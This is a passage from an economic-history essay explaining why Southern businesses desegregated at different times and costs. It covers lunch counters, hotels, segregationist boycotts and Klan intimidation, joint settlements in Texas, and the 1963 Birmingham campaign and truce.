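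A city was listed if it had even one desegregated facility of a given kind. A city like Atlanta, where nearly every hotel was still segregated in 1964, would count as much as one where every hotel had desegregated. The figures therefore measure how easily the first business of each kind gave way. This makes it more striking that restaurants had desegregated in fewer cities than hotels, since almost every city has many more restaurants and so many more chances for one of them to desegregate. The low figure for theatres may partly reflect how few there were.

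Each industry's exposure explains much of this order. The table combines Luders's list of vulnerable sectors with inferences from how each business earned its money.

| Business | What protest could cost it | What it feared from conceding | Cities with at least one desegregated, May 1963 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety and department stores | High: all their Black trade, nervous white shoppers, pickets elsewhere | High at first, lower once others had tried it | 204 (lunch counters) |
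| City buses | Very high: most riders were Black | Low in fares | not counted |
| Hotels and motels | Moderate: travellers' and convention trade | Moderate: guests seldom knew one another | 163 |
| Restaurants | Low to moderate: occupied seats, but little Black trade to lose | High: white regulars with other places to eat | 141 |
| Theatres | Moderate: pickets, some Black trade | Moderate to high | 109 |
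| Textile mills and other factories | Low: distant buyers | High: white workers' jobs and wages | not counted |
| Agriculture | Low: distant buyers | High: control of labour and local politics | not counted |

Buses were by far the most exposed. About 75 percent of Montgomery's bus riders were Black, and the boycott cost the bus service an estimated $3,000 a day in fares, according to the historian Kevin A. Young, or more than $1 million over almost thirteen months. A company in that position could have lost every white passenger and still kept most of its income, so its disruption costs exceeded its concession costs and it should have conceded at once. But city buses operated under segregation laws, so a company could not legally desegregate on its own.

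Restaurants were in almost the opposite position. Students could fill their seats as easily as a lunch counter's, but normal trade returned once the students left, because Black customers had no purchases to withdraw. Most restaurants also had no branches in New York to picket. In Greensboro, the owners of restaurants, theatres and motels thought the 1960 protests were a problem only for variety stores. They changed their minds in 1963, when new demonstrations targeted them.

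Hotels are harder to classify. A motel guest stays for a night or two and may never learn who slept in the next room, so concession costs should be low. But Ivan Allen, the mayor of Atlanta, recalled years of "endless meetings" with hotel and restaurant owners in which every agreement split them. Wright also quotes a Justice Department memo from late 1963 that described a "curious patchwork pattern", in which most lunch counters had integrated but restaurants had not, and theatres had but drive-ins had not. The two costs explain some of these differences, but others are hard to explain by exposure, such as the one between theatres and drive-ins, where customers sit in their own cars.

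A cotton mill had no seats for protesters to occupy, and it sold its cloth to buyers who had never visited the town. Strikes by Black workers could hardly stop it, since the textile industry almost completely excluded them from jobs tending machines, a practice that Wright traces back to the Civil War. The more thoroughly a mill excluded Black workers, the less they could hurt it by refusing to work. Protesters would also have been demanding jobs rather than service, in a region where, as Wright puts it, Black wages typically peaked about where white wages began. White mill workers would therefore have had more to lose from a concession than white diners did from sitting next to Black customers.

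Planters were even safer because they sold cotton on distant markets, and many of the Black families who might have protested depended on them for work, housing and credit. Luders (2012), in *Patterns of Regional Change*, contrasted successful voter registration drives in Atlanta with those in Greenwood, a Mississippi cotton town, which met "stunning defeat". Greenwood's retailers were still vulnerable, however. Young reports that Black shoppers boycotted downtown businesses for twenty months and won changes to the city's hiring practices in 1964. The same town could resist one demand almost completely and be open to pressure on another, depending on who bore the costs.

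### Little Rock and the fear of losing investment

Bankers, property developers and the officials who recruited new factories had no counters for students to occupy, and most sold nothing that Black shoppers could boycott with much effect. But they could lose investment from outside the South, and after 1957 they had an example to worry about.

In September 1957 Orval Faubus, the governor of Arkansas, used the National Guard to stop nine Black students from entering Central High School in Little Rock, where a federal court had ordered desegregation. A white mob gathered, and President Eisenhower sent soldiers to escort the students in. A year later Faubus closed the city's public high schools for the whole school year. Business leaders, most of whom had kept quiet, came to believe that the crisis had stopped companies from building new plants in the city. In May 1959, after segregationists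 on the school board tried to dismiss more than forty teachers and other staff, businessmen helped organize a vote that removed three segregationists from the board. The high schools reopened that August with a handful of Black students.

It is hard to know how much investment Little Rock lost, because the crisis began just as the United States entered a recession and companies were building fewer factories everywhere. But the fear of losing investment influenced business leaders in other cities. Those in Atlanta cited Little Rock when they argued for keeping their own schools open in 1961. Luders describes school desegregation in Atlanta as relatively easy compared with the long struggle in New Orleans, though he says both cities made only token changes.

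This kind of loss does not fit the idea of a disruption cost well. The students in Little Rock only tried to attend school, and the governor and the mob did most of the damage to the city's reputation. Still, the damage gave bankers and developers a reason to want a settlement, and they had little to lose from one because the schools and lunch counters that would change were not theirs. They could not desegregate a Woolworth's themselves, but they could press the merchants, the mayor and the school board to act, which makes them third parties in Luders's terms.

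Their pressure worked best against public disorder. An investor might avoid a city with soldiers outside its high school, but a segregated lunch counter was less likely to put him off if nobody was protesting. A banker who wanted quiet could therefore get it by persuading either the merchants to desegregate or the students to go home. Biggs and Andrews list Little Rock among the cities whose lunch counters stayed segregated through 1961 despite strong local organizations and considerable protest. The downtown stores there desegregated only in early 1963, after students started a new sit-in campaign.

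## Segregationist pressure and the price of giving in

Logan notes in *Competition and Discrimination in Public Accommodations* that business owners in the 1950s and 1960s routinely described segregation as the most profitable policy, given what white customers wanted. A business that desegregated could lose those customers, and segregationists could also organize a boycott of it or attack its premises and the people who ran it. Banks, landlords and officials could make it hard for the owner to stay in business.

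### Customers who left by themselves

White customers could each decide on their own to eat somewhere else, so an owner could fear losing them even in a town with no active segregationist group.

Cook, Jones and colleagues (2023) studied how far the mix of customers affected whether businesses discriminated. They used the *Negro Motorist Green Books*, travel guides published from 1936 to 1966 that listed businesses willing to serve Black travellers. White deaths in the Second World War and Black migration had changed the mix of customers in a county for reasons unrelated to business owners' views. According to Ohio Ag Connection, a 10 percent rise in a county's Black population was associated with an average rise of 2.2 percent in the share of hotels that did not discriminate, compared with 0.6 percent for restaurants and 0.2 percent for petrol stations.

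Owners therefore responded only weakly to who their customers were, which is consistent with seeking profit. If Black residents went from 20 to 22 percent of a county, nearly four fifths of customers would still be white, and an owner who feared losing them would have little reason to change. Logan, one of the four economists, concluded that Black Americans would never have gained equal access without the Civil Rights Act.

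### Ford, Falstaff and the Citizens' Councils

The Citizens' Councils, which publicly renounced violence, encouraged economic pressure on sympathetic white people too, according to South Carolina Encyclopedia's *Citizens' Councils*. During the Montgomery bus boycott, segregationists in parts of the Deep South were also boycotting three national brands, Ford, Falstaff beer and Philip Morris cigarettes, which people nicknamed "The Three Fs". Time's *The Land of Boycott* said Ford was probably the worst affected.

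Segregationists blamed Ford for civil rights spending by the Fund for the Republic, an organization outside its control, though Ford itself had conceded nothing. Bunk's *The Overlooked Origins of the War on Bud Light* recounts that in 1956 a segregationist leader in Louisiana told two reporters he expected Ford's dealers to stop the company's contributions, or "there isn't going to be a damn Ford sold in the South". Dealers were a sensible target because they lived among the boycotters and could complain to the company.

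An Alabama dealer said his sales were down 50 percent and partly blamed the boycott. Another, in Selma, said the criticism hurt because "we haven't got the Negro trade", so he had nobody to replace the white buyers he lost. Ford's Memphis plant put stickers on its car windows that read "Built in the South by Mid-Southerners", and segregationists answered with a racist parody. Around 1960 the Citizens' Council of Greater New Orleans was still campaigning against the company. Watson Institute's *Dont Buy a Ford Ever Again* (2020), a school lesson on one of the Council's leaflets, describes the boycott as an attempt to influence companies that the Council believed supported integration.

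Falstaff got out of trouble faster. Late in 1955 the brewery bought one of its Black salesmen a $500 life membership of the NAACP, to help him deal with Black customers. The White Sentinel, a segregationist paper, printed a photograph of a vice-president, Karl Vollmer, handing over the cheque. Copies circulated in the Mississippi Delta, and Falstaff's sales there fell. Vollmer flew to Jackson, Mississippi, and said that no officer of the company had ever commented on the NAACP's principles, favourably or otherwise. The Jackson Citizens' Council then declared Falstaff innocent. Sales recovered, Time reported, although some Black drinkers in Memphis were angry at the statement and switched to other beers.

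Black customers could punish companies too. Gulf Life, a Florida insurer that did about $6 million of business a year with Black customers, faced a boycott when one of its directors ran for governor as a segregationist. It quickly dropped him from the board.

The Jackson Council made its threat more effective by letting Falstaff off, because other firms could see that backing down worked. Segregationists were less careful when they boycotted Philco over what they took to be an interracial couple in a television play it sponsored, although both actors were Black. A firm that expects segregationists to punish it whatever it does has less reason to avoid conceding to the civil rights movement, since its concession cost includes only the losses that conceding adds.

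### Violence, loans and premises

James Brock ran the Monson Motor Lodge in St. Augustine, Florida, where Martin Luther King led a campaign in 1964. That June, Brock poured acid into the motel's swimming pool while protesters were in it. He served Black customers after the Civil Rights Act became law in July. UPI's *Florida Restaurant Caught in Civil Rights Crossfire* (1964) covered the attacks by white segregationists that followed.

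According to The Antique Christ (2014), a blog that draws on the historian David Colburn, members of the Ku Klux Klan marched with signs outside the Monson and other desegregated businesses. Brock was close to financial ruin and went back to segregation to make them leave. Within a few days, a judge ordered restaurants and motels to serve Black customers. Brock obeyed, and someone threw two Molotov cocktails at his restaurant.

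According to *The Monson Motor Lodge of St. Augustine*, a history on the website of the roadside store chain Stuckey's, Brock could not get bank loans for repairs and declared bankruptcy in 1965. The banks may have been punishing him, or they may have refused because the motel had lost its customers and was likely to burn again.

The members of the Citizens' Councils included bankers, judges and politicians, according to EBSCO's *White Citizens' Councils*, so bankers had the opportunity to punish people. An owner who needed a loan, a lease or a licence might have to ask a Council member for it. Officials could also act openly, as in Albany, where the city commission blocked businesses that tried to concede.

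In Bogalusa, Louisiana, the Klan used nearly all these methods against one man, Ralph Blumberg, who owned the radio station WBOX. He and five other white civic leaders invited Brooks Hays, a former congressman, to meet white and Black leaders in January 1965 and discuss how to avoid racial conflict. In a pamphlet, the Klan claimed to have members in every kind of business in the area and threatened anyone who attended. The organizers cancelled the meeting.

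Blumberg then broadcast a mild editorial saying that the Civil Rights Act was the law and that there would be trouble if the town did not obey it. According to the Southern Poverty Law Center's *Battling the Klan in the 1960s*, he received constant death threats against himself, his wife and his children, and someone smashed the family's car windows and fired seven bullets into the station's transmitter. Time's *If Ever a Devil* reports six shots and adds that Klansmen forced the station out of its rented quarters and into a trailer. The Klan also organized a boycott of the station's advertisers, and nearly all of them withdrew their commercials.

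Blumberg stopped broadcasting civil rights editorials, hoping that the Klan would relent. Unlike Falstaff, he gained nothing by backing down, and he closed the station a couple of months before he testified to a congressional committee in 1966. The Klan also boycotted Mobil petrol stations that competed with one owned by its second-in-command, so some of its victims may have done nothing to provoke it.

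Few such cases are recorded, partly because most owners avoided the risk. In *Jewish Merchants and Black Customers in the Age of Jim Crow*, the historian Clive Webb describes a Jewish merchant who warned an employee, Aaron Bronson, that white Protestants were already suspicious enough of Jews. "I'm here for a living, not a crusade," he said. Bronson later opened his own store and kept to small acts of kindness toward his Black customers.

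### Why the same concession was cheap in some towns

Several punishments, each unlikely, could together change an owner's mind about conceding. The invented store discussed earlier expects to lose 6,000 by holding out and 5,200 in white trade by conceding. Suppose segregationists are active in its town, and its owner also worries about a boycott, a firebomb and a refused loan.

| What might follow from conceding | Loss if it happens | Probability | Expected cost |
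|---|---|---|---|
| White customers leave by themselves | 5,200 | 100% | 5,200 |
| Segregationists organize a boycott | 5,200 | 10% | 520 |
| Someone firebombs the store | 50,000 | 1% | 500 |
| The bank refuses a loan | 10,000 | 5% | 500 |
| Total | | | 6,720 |

The owner now refuses to concede, although each of the three added risks is small. Any one of them alone would leave the total below 6,000 and he would still concede, but any two would push it high enough that he refuses. In a town where segregationists are disorganized, all three risks are close to zero, and the same concession costs 5,200.

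Luders thought most of the South was closer to the second kind of town. Violence and intimidation were widespread in the segregationist strongholds of Alabama, Louisiana and Mississippi, but elsewhere he called the opposition "often anemic". White residents might scuffle with students at a lunch counter, or organize briefly when a school was about to integrate, but the effort seldom lasted. If segregationists were certain to boycott the invented store, but it lost only 100 a week for three weeks, its total loss would be 300 and the owner would still concede to the movement. Biggs and Andrews also found that desegregation was more likely where opposition was weak.

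Opponents also needed advance notice to organize. Nashville's six stores desegregated with no press coverage beforehand, so segregationists had no date to plan around.

Local leaders could make a boycott or an attack more or less likely. A Council that included the town's bankers and judges could do a great deal of harm. Where such men wanted investment and quiet, as many in Little Rock did by 1959, an owner who desegregated presumably had less to fear from them. Federal judges could also restrain opponents. In 1965 a court barred Klan members in the parish around Bogalusa from interfering with Black residents' civil rights, and Time's *Wisdom on Bogalusa* reported that Klan members could no longer use economic coercion to keep people from voting. Blumberg closed WBOX at about the same time.

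### What happened to sales

In *Sharing the Prize*, Wright asked why white Southerners had for so long defended a system that did not serve their economic interests. He argues that most owners of shops and lunch counters made the same mistake about white customers as the variety chains. By the summer of 1963, merchant groups in most large cities had made peace with the protesters, and Wright cites interviews from the time in which business owners said they were surprised and relieved by the effect on their trade. The book also found that department store profits rose after desegregation, according to the legal historian Christopher Schmidt's review in Jotwell.

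Rising profits do not prove that white customers stayed. The whole Southern economy grew faster after the civil rights laws, so a store could have lost some white customers and still earned more. According to History News Network, Wright attributes the faster growth to the settling of the racial conflict, which let business and political leaders return to promoting growth. Harris, the Woolworth manager in Greensboro, said his profits never recovered. But the owners' surprise is good evidence that white customers stayed, because the owners had predicted the opposite and had no obvious reason to admit they were wrong.

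It is weaker evidence about businesses that had not yet desegregated. If Luders is right, the first to give in tended to have the least to lose, so a variety store's good experience might not carry over to a restaurant with white regulars. Many stores had also desegregated at the same time as their competitors, so the fear of losing customers by conceding alone may have been realistic.

Mistaken forecasts are consistent with Luders's theory, but they could be expensive. Suppose the invented store's owner expects conceding to cost 10,400 when it would really cost 1,000. Since the sit-ins cost him 300 a week, he will give in only if he expects them to last at least 35 weeks. With an accurate forecast, four weeks would have been enough. If the students stay for 34 weeks, he loses 10,200 to avoid losing 1,000.

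The theory does not explain where this mistaken belief came from. Owners may have had little to go on except what white customers told them, and customers lose nothing by threatening to leave. Some owners may also have preferred segregation themselves and used their customers as an excuse. In that case, the concession cost was partly the owners' own dislike of the change, which would not appear in sales records.

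If the fear was sincere, it should have faded as evidence accumulated, and it did in the national chains. As local settlements spread, many chains that had resisted them dropped their opposition to a federal law on public accommodations, which Wright describes as collective learning. But in November 1963 a Justice Department memo reported "virtually no breakthroughs" in desegregating private businesses since mid-October. By then owners in many towns could see stores that had desegregated without disaster. Those who still refused may have faced higher costs than those stores did, or may not have been thinking mainly about money.

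## Conceding together: joint settlements and Birmingham in 1963

An owner's fear of conceding depended partly on what his competitors did. If only one lunch counter on a street desegregated, a white customer who objected could walk to the next one, but if they all desegregated on the same day, he had to accept it, eat at home or find a restaurant that was still segregated. Merchants in several Southern towns therefore sought joint settlements, agreements under which competing businesses concede at the same time.

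### Two stores on one street

Two stores like the invented one discussed earlier are in a town where segregationists will boycott any store that concedes alone. Each owner expects to lose 6,000 if both hold out, 10,400 if he concedes alone, and 2,600 if both concede. If he holds out while his rival concedes, the students still cost him 6,000, but he gains an assumed 2,000 from white customers who leave his rival, so his net loss is 4,000.

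| | Store B concedes | Store B holds out |
|---|---|---|
| **Store A concedes** | A loses 2,600, B loses 2,600 | A loses 10,400, B loses 4,000 |
| **Store A holds out** | A loses 4,000, B loses 10,400 | A loses 6,000, B loses 6,000 |

A's owner loses less if he does what he expects B to do. If B concedes, he loses 2,600 by conceding and 4,000 by holding out. If B holds out, he loses 10,400 by conceding and 6,000 by holding out. Economists call this an assurance problem because each owner will concede if he is sure that the other will. Both would prefer to concede together, but they can hold out for months because each would lose more by conceding alone.

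A promise can solve an assurance problem if each owner believes the other's, since neither gains by breaking it. If p is the probability that B concedes, A's owner expects to lose 2,600p + 10,400(1 − p) by conceding and 4,000p + 6,000(1 − p) by holding out. He expects to lose less by conceding only when p is above about 76 percent, so a vague expression of goodwill from B's owner would not be enough.

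If the customers who switch are instead worth 4,000 to the store that holds out, that store loses only 2,000 when its rival concedes, less than the 2,600 it would lose by conceding too. Each owner then does better to hold out whatever the other does, so each loses 6,000 when both could have lost only 2,600. A promise cannot solve this prisoner's dilemma because each owner gains by breaking his word. With these figures, the problem changes from assurance to prisoner's dilemma when the switching customers are worth more than 3,400.

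Someone else can make conceding the better choice again by punishing the store that holds out. A city ordinance covering every store, like the one Harris wanted in Greensboro, would do this, and so could the students. If those who had won at store A joined the sit-in at store B and doubled its protest losses to 12,000, B would lose 8,000 even after gaining 4,000 from new customers, and its owner would concede. Biggs and Andrews note that protesters typically targeted all the downtown lunch counters, and that organizers in Atlanta and Jacksonville sent demonstrators to several at once. This gave every store a reason to settle and kept any of them from profiting much while its neighbours suffered.

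### How merchants arranged to move at once

In the spring of 1960, the sociologist Kenneth Morland visited three Texas cities that had desegregated their lunch counters early. Morland (1960), *Lunch-Counter Desegregation in Corpus Christi, Galveston, and San Antonio, Texas*, suggests that many managers faced an assurance problem, meaning that each was willing to desegregate if the others did too.

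In Galveston, high school students began sitting in on 11 March, after discussions in their American history class. A committee of eleven white residents, including lawyers and clergymen, arranged a meeting with the store managers. One manager, who had lived in the city longer than the others, said he would desegregate if they would. Committee members credited him with changing the course of the meeting. According to Morland, the parties carried out the agreement in every detail, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma an owner might say the same thing and then refuse to desegregate.

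Nine stores put their conditions in writing. They would open their counters on Tuesday 5 April, because they expected few customers that day. Black high school students would stay away for the first two weeks and would not come in large groups after that. Nobody would tell the press until the counters had opened, and nobody would say that the stores had acted "to avoid violence", since this might attract extremists.

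The agreement also protected two drugstores that were not ready to desegregate. For a month, Black residents would not picket them, boycott them or try to eat there. In the two-store example, this would spare the store that holds out its 6,000 loss from protest, so it would profit from its new customers. If Galveston's managers had expected many white customers to switch to stores that held out, more of them should have asked for the exemption. San Antonio offered a similar thirty-day exemption, and Joske's was the only large downtown store to ask for more time. It then desegregated its basement cafeteria but not its more fashionable dining rooms, and Black residents began to picket it.

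Few customers switched. One Galveston drugstore lost four accounts and another lost two, and one woman came in the next day to reopen the account her husband had closed and to apologize for him. A drugstore with 40 seats compared its sales for 1 to 19 April 1960 with those for the same dates in 1959. Lunch-counter sales were about the same, and sales in the rest of the store were several hundred dollars higher. But Easter fell on 17 April in 1960 and on 29 March in 1959, so at least part of the increase was probably Easter shopping.

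Managers could also cooperate to keep segregation. Those in San Antonio had informally agreed to refuse Black customers before clergymen brought them together in March. At that meeting, a chain store manager reported that business had fallen by 45 to 60 percent at some of his company's stores that had faced demonstrations, and almost all the managers then agreed to desegregate. Losses in other cities were enough to persuade them because they expected the same to happen to them.

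The Woolworth in Corpus Christi began seating Black customers in the autumn of 1958. Its manager made the decision without consulting anyone, after a member of the NAACP visited him. He had a few complaints from other merchants and white customers but noticed no loss of business. Four other downtown stores still waited until March 1960 and then changed together. The city's Citizens' Council was weak, and a third of the population was Latin American, so going first probably hurt a store less there than in Alabama.

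A Galveston manager told Morland that the white community would have been "up in arms" if the stores had desegregated without the sit-ins, but that desegregation became defensible once the sit-ins had started. White customers seem to have blamed an owner less for yielding to pressure than for desegregating voluntarily. This complicates Luders's comparison of two separate costs, because the same protest that raised the disruption cost also lowered the concession cost.

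Nashville's six stores desegregated together on a trial basis. A trial limits what an owner can lose if his worst forecast is right. In the invented town, an owner who expects to lose 200 a week for a year would risk 10,400 by conceding for good, but only 1,600 by conceding for eight weeks. If customers left, he could return to segregation, though the students would presumably come back too. The stores also said nothing beforehand, so no rival could advertise that it was still segregated.

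In Durham, nine establishments desegregated after pressure from local economic and political leaders. Merchants in Knoxville, Tennessee, like chain managers in Austin, were reluctant to desegregate without locally owned stores. According to a record of the city's 1960 negotiations on Google Arts & Culture, the merchants proposed bringing in more local stores "to balance the chain stores". Local partners made the chains less conspicuous, which eased a fear of standing out as outsiders that was separate from the fear of losing lunch customers to the shop next door.

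The Knoxville merchants also wanted the mayor's committee to win the approval of community groups, so that others would share the blame. Such negotiations could collapse at any point. A group of Knoxville students met one afternoon to plan for the change and learned that the stores had called it off.

### Birmingham's merchants and Bull Connor

In Birmingham, Alabama, one of the most strictly segregated cities in the South, merchants could not settle this way because the city government opposed them. Eugene "Bull" Connor, the commissioner of public safety, controlled the police and the fire department. David Vann, a white lawyer who negotiated for the merchants and later became mayor, said in a 1985 interview (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, *Eyes on the Prize; Interview with David Vann*) that they had agreed some time before 1963 to take down the signs marking separate drinking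 fountains and dressing rooms. Connor let them know that he would arrest them if they did.

The merchants had made that agreement after at least one boycott or while expecting more, though Vann did not date it exactly. Because Alabama law prohibited boycotts, students from Miles College and other colleges called the one they began in March 1962 a "selective buying campaign". They urged Black residents to shop in nearby Tuscaloosa or by mail order, and to "wear old clothes for freedom". According to Time's *The South*, the students claimed that 80 percent of the city's Black residents were taking part. Asked about the boycott, one white merchant told the magazine, "Just tell us how the hell to get out of it." The campaign ended in June without winning changes at the stores.

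A joint settlement removes the threat that a competitor will take a store's customers, but it couldn't protect Birmingham's store owners from Connor, the police commissioner, who could arrest them all. The businessmen had to remove him before they could safely concede.

Sidney Smyer had already begun trying to do this. He ran a property company, had served in the state legislature, and in 1961 was about to become president of the Chamber of Commerce. That May, while he was at a Rotary convention in Tokyo, newspapers there printed a photograph of a mob beating Freedom Riders at Birmingham's bus station. Connor had kept the police away from the station. Vann believed that the picture, as much as anything else, convinced Smyer that something had to change. Businessmen had supported Connor's election, but they had not expected this. When Smyer returned, he formed a committee of about four hundred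 lawyers, manufacturers and other leading residents to study the city's racial situation.

Smyer, like the property developers in Little Rock, had a great deal of downtown real estate to protect but no lunch counter to desegregate. In May 1963 he said he was "still a segregationist" but "not a damn fool."

Vann proposed replacing the three commissioners with a mayor and a council of nine. His volunteers collected about 12,000 signatures, almost all in one day, and the city's voters approved the change in November 1962. Connor then ran for mayor and lost to Albert Boutwell, a more moderate segregationist, on 2 April 1963, according to The 60s at 50 (2013), a blog of civil rights chronology. But the old commissioners said they had been elected for four years and refused to leave. For 37 days the city had two governments. Vann recalled that on Tuesdays the commission met and passed its measures,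 then the nine new councillors walked in and did the same.

### April and May 1963

The day after Connor's defeat, the Alabama Christian Movement for Human Rights, led by the minister Fred Shuttlesworth, issued a list of demands called the Birmingham Manifesto. The group began sit-ins and another boycott with Martin Luther King's SCLC. They wanted desegregated stores, jobs for Black workers in the stores and in city government, reopened parks and a biracial committee to plan further changes. According to Bhamwiki's *Birmingham Campaign*, the leaders planned to keep Black shoppers out of the downtown business district for six weeks, timed for the run-up to Easter, the second busiest shopping season of the year. Organizers walked around downtown to make sure Black shoppers kept away.

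Vann and some Black leaders were annoyed with King. They had worked to defeat Connor and believed that Boutwell would keep his commitments to them, such as hiring Black police officers. On 12 April police arrested King for defying a ban on demonstrations. He wrote his "Letter from Birmingham Jail" before his release on 20 April.

On 2 May the organizers sent out schoolchildren. The Birmingham News counted 319 arrests that day, and police took those arrested to jail in school buses. The next day Connor used police dogs and fire hoses. Vann remembered a Black businessman complaining to him on the phone about King, then breaking off because he could see firemen rolling a little girl down the street with a hose. Vann said the Black community stood behind King "like one man" from that moment.

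By Monday 6 May the jails were close to full. That day nearly 800 people marched from the 16th Street Baptist Church to jail, and police arrested more than 200 others at picket lines in the business district, according to Barnett Wright, the editor of The Birmingham Times. On Tuesday the organizers sent large numbers of demonstrators into the business district. The young people were less well trained in nonviolence than King's other demonstrators, and one day a group of them ran through downtown, frightening several businessmen. The sheriff told the businessmen that if nothing changed he would have to put barbed wire around Legion Field, the football stadium, and hold the prisoners there.

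The historian Kevin Young writes that five weeks of protest cost Birmingham's businesses millions in sales. The Federal Reserve's *Weekly Department Store Sales* (1963) gives more precise figures, though only as percentages. Department store sales in greater Birmingham were 10 percent lower than a year earlier in the week ending 27 April, 14 percent lower the next week, and 19 percent lower in the week ending 11 May. In the surrounding Federal Reserve district, which ran from New Orleans to Miami, sales were 18 percent higher in the April week and about 6 percent higher in the week ending 11 May.

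Birmingham therefore trailed its district by about 25 to 28 percentage points. Some of this gap predated the campaign. In the first three months of 1963, sales had fallen 3 percent at Birmingham's stores and risen about 6 percent across the district, a gap of 9 points. The protest may explain the remaining 16 to 19 points. Its true effect could have been larger, because the 1962 boycott had probably depressed the sales used for comparison and the figures for greater Birmingham included stores outside downtown.

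Black shoppers alone probably did not cause a fall this size. The Chamber of Commerce estimated that Black residents were 36 percent of the city's population but had only about 12 percent of its purchasing power, according to a paper in the Civil Rights Movement Archive. Even if all of them had stopped buying from department stores, sales should have fallen by only around 12 percent. As in Greensboro, many white shoppers must have stayed at home, here to avoid the crowds, hoses and police dogs, so Connor's methods were adding to the merchants' losses.

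### Bargaining without a government

The merchants and the commissioners faced very different costs. A department store lost sales every week the protests continued. Connor had no sales to lose and faced no election soon. His supporters were white voters who admired his defiance, and a settlement would have embarrassed him in front of them. The city paid for policing and jails, but the commissioners were spending public money and expected to lose their offices if the courts ruled against them. On Luders's grid, Connor was a resister, and the large stores had become accommodators or vacillators.

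The organizers had counted on this difference. Abraham Woods, one of them, said they hoped business owners would "pressure the city". But the merchants could not secure the city's agreement in May 1963, because nobody knew which city government was legal.

A vice-president of Sears, a national chain with a store downtown, phoned Vann to ask whether he could arrange negotiations. Vann called Arthur Shores, a Black civil rights lawyer. Each man put together a committee, and the committees met that night. King's aide Andrew Young spoke for him. Burke Marshall, the head of the Justice Department's civil rights division, and Boutwell's executive secretary sat in. King said in a television discussion that June, preserved by Historic Films, that there had been no real dialogue before Marshall came.

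Vann told the Black negotiators that they had to find a settlement the private sector could carry out by itself. Within a few days, he said, King's speeches moved from schools, parks and police jobs to signs, lunch counters and work in the stores. This lowered the cost of conceding and limited the demands to things the merchants could grant. Vann then asked the merchants what each could do. One said his chief tailor was Black and already knew the customers, who would not find it unusual if the tailor started selling to them. In the end, seven stores were ready to promote or hire Black workers quickly.

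A larger group, the Senior Citizens' Committee, had to approve the terms. "Senior" referred to the members' standing, not their age. Bhamwiki's *Birmingham Truce* describes the committee as a hundred business leaders, twelve of them Black, formed through the Chamber of Commerce and headed by Smyer. Like the committees in Texas, it let each merchant see that the others had agreed.

King would not sign while his followers were in jail, and the merchants could not release them. According to Vann, the United Auto Workers, a trade union, lent $300,000 as security for bail. He thought Robert Kennedy, the attorney general, had arranged the loan. It was in Vann's name, and it took him about seven years to get free of it because some prisoners had given false names.

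The businessmen then needed someone to announce the settlement. Vann remembered a room full of them, none eager to do it, until Smyer said he would if nobody else did. This was another version of the going-first problem, because signing together protected the merchants' trade, but whoever spoke to the press would attract most of the anger. Smyer could withstand that anger better than a shopkeeper could. He and King held separate press conferences on 10 May while Vann waited in a hotel room near a telephone. Vann and Andrew Young were to obtain a correction if either man said something the other side could not accept, but neither man needed one.

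It is harder to say whether King should have waited for Boutwell. Vann came to think that King's campaign was aimed at the whole United States rather than Birmingham, but he still felt that the new government deserved a chance. Wyatt Tee Walker, one of King's strategists, told Vann that the movement had seen a last chance to demonstrate against Connor. Waiting would have lowered the merchants' concession cost, because nobody would have arrested them for taking down signs. It would also have lowered the disruption cost, because a more careful mayor would not have used police dogs. Andrew Young believed that the boycott and mass arrests would have worked without Connor. The movement's defeat in Albany, where the police were careful, is evidence against Young's view, though Albany's commission also blocked businesses that wanted to concede.

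### What each side had promised

King announced four points. Bhamwiki prints a written text with different deadlines and narrower promises.

| Subject | As King announced it | In the written text |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting rooms | In stages within 90 days | Within 3 days of the end of demonstrations |
| Signs on toilets and drinking fountains | In stages within 90 days | Within 30 days of a court order deciding the city government |
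| Lunch counters | In stages within 90 days | A programme to start within 60 days of the court order |
| Jobs | Black clerks and salesmen within 60 days | At least one salesperson or cashier within 60 days of the court order |
| Talks | Communication restored within two weeks | A committee on race and employment within 15 days, with its members' names made public |
| Jailed protesters | Release on bond or personal recognizance | Not covered |

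The court order mattered because it would remove Connor from office. On 10 May nobody knew when it would come, but the written text's deadlines for taking down signs and seating Black customers ran from the order, so merchants would not have to do either while Connor could still arrest them. The Alabama Supreme Court ruled on 23 May, which made 22 July the deadline for starting to desegregate the lunch counters. King's 90 days ran out on 8 August.

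The movement settled for much less than it had demanded in April. Real Time 1960s' *Full Agreement Reached in Birmingham* reports that the movement's leaders scaled down their demands and took promises in place of immediate action. The white negotiators could only promise to recommend that the city drop charges against 2,400 protesters.

The two sides also disagreed about the number of jobs. Vann recalled a promise of at least three clerks, but when a reporter in New York asked Shuttlesworth why he had settled for three in all of downtown, he answered that he meant three in every store. Vann said the settlement almost collapsed.

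### Holding the agreement together

Art Hanes, the president of the old commission, called the businessmen "weak-kneed quisling traitors". The New York Times, as quoted in The 60s at 50, reported that the accord committed white business and civic leaders "but not city officials". Smyer was the only businessman who had publicly put his name to it. Segregationists therefore had no list of stores to boycott, and Black residents could not say which store had broken its word. Secrecy had done Nashville's students little harm because the six stores opened their counters on the day the public found out. In Birmingham the stores had weeks to act, and reporters asked on the first day whether the white negotiators were sincere.

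On the night of 11 May bombs exploded at the home of King's brother and at the Gaston Motel, the campaign's headquarters. Black residents rioted for several hours, about fifty people were hurt, and President Kennedy moved troops near the city. This was the most dangerous moment for the agreement, but the bombs were aimed at the movement's leaders and did not make it more expensive for a merchant to take down a sign. If the merchants had withdrawn, the marches would have resumed. King's side had as much reason to keep its word, because nobody had yet carried out the promises it had won. Smyer spelled out the terms in the Birmingham Post-Herald on 14 May (*Agreement spelled out by Smyer*, 1963).

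Reports of a white boycott followed. The Harvard Crimson's *'No Unusual Incidents' in Birmingham* reported that a spot check of downtown department stores on 16 May found business running "from good to subnormal". Because every major store was in the agreement, anyone joining the boycott had to give up shopping downtown.

Shuttlesworth's side came closer to ending the truce. After the settlement he printed handbills urging schoolchildren to boycott their schools. Vann thought the handbills broke the promise of a sixty-day cooling-off period and called Andrew Young in Atlanta, who flew in, read them and agreed. By five o'clock King had arrived and was telling a courtyard full of teenagers to go back to class. Vann said this made King more credible, because it showed he would keep an agreement when his own allies wanted to break it. Solving an assurance problem requires this kind of trust on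 both sides, and the merchants were giving up segregation partly in return for quiet.

Boutwell's government took office on 23 May. According to Bhamwiki, the stores timed the opening of their lunch counters to coincide with the court-ordered desegregation of the city's schools, which began that September. If so, they opened about a month later than King's version of the settlement required. The stores may still have kept the promise in the written text, because a "programme" could begin well before the counters opened. Bhamwiki calls the gains overall "nominal", and Vann said in 1985 that they looked like a molehill. Violence continued after the settlement, and on 15 September Klansmen bombed the 16th Street Baptist Church and killed four girls.

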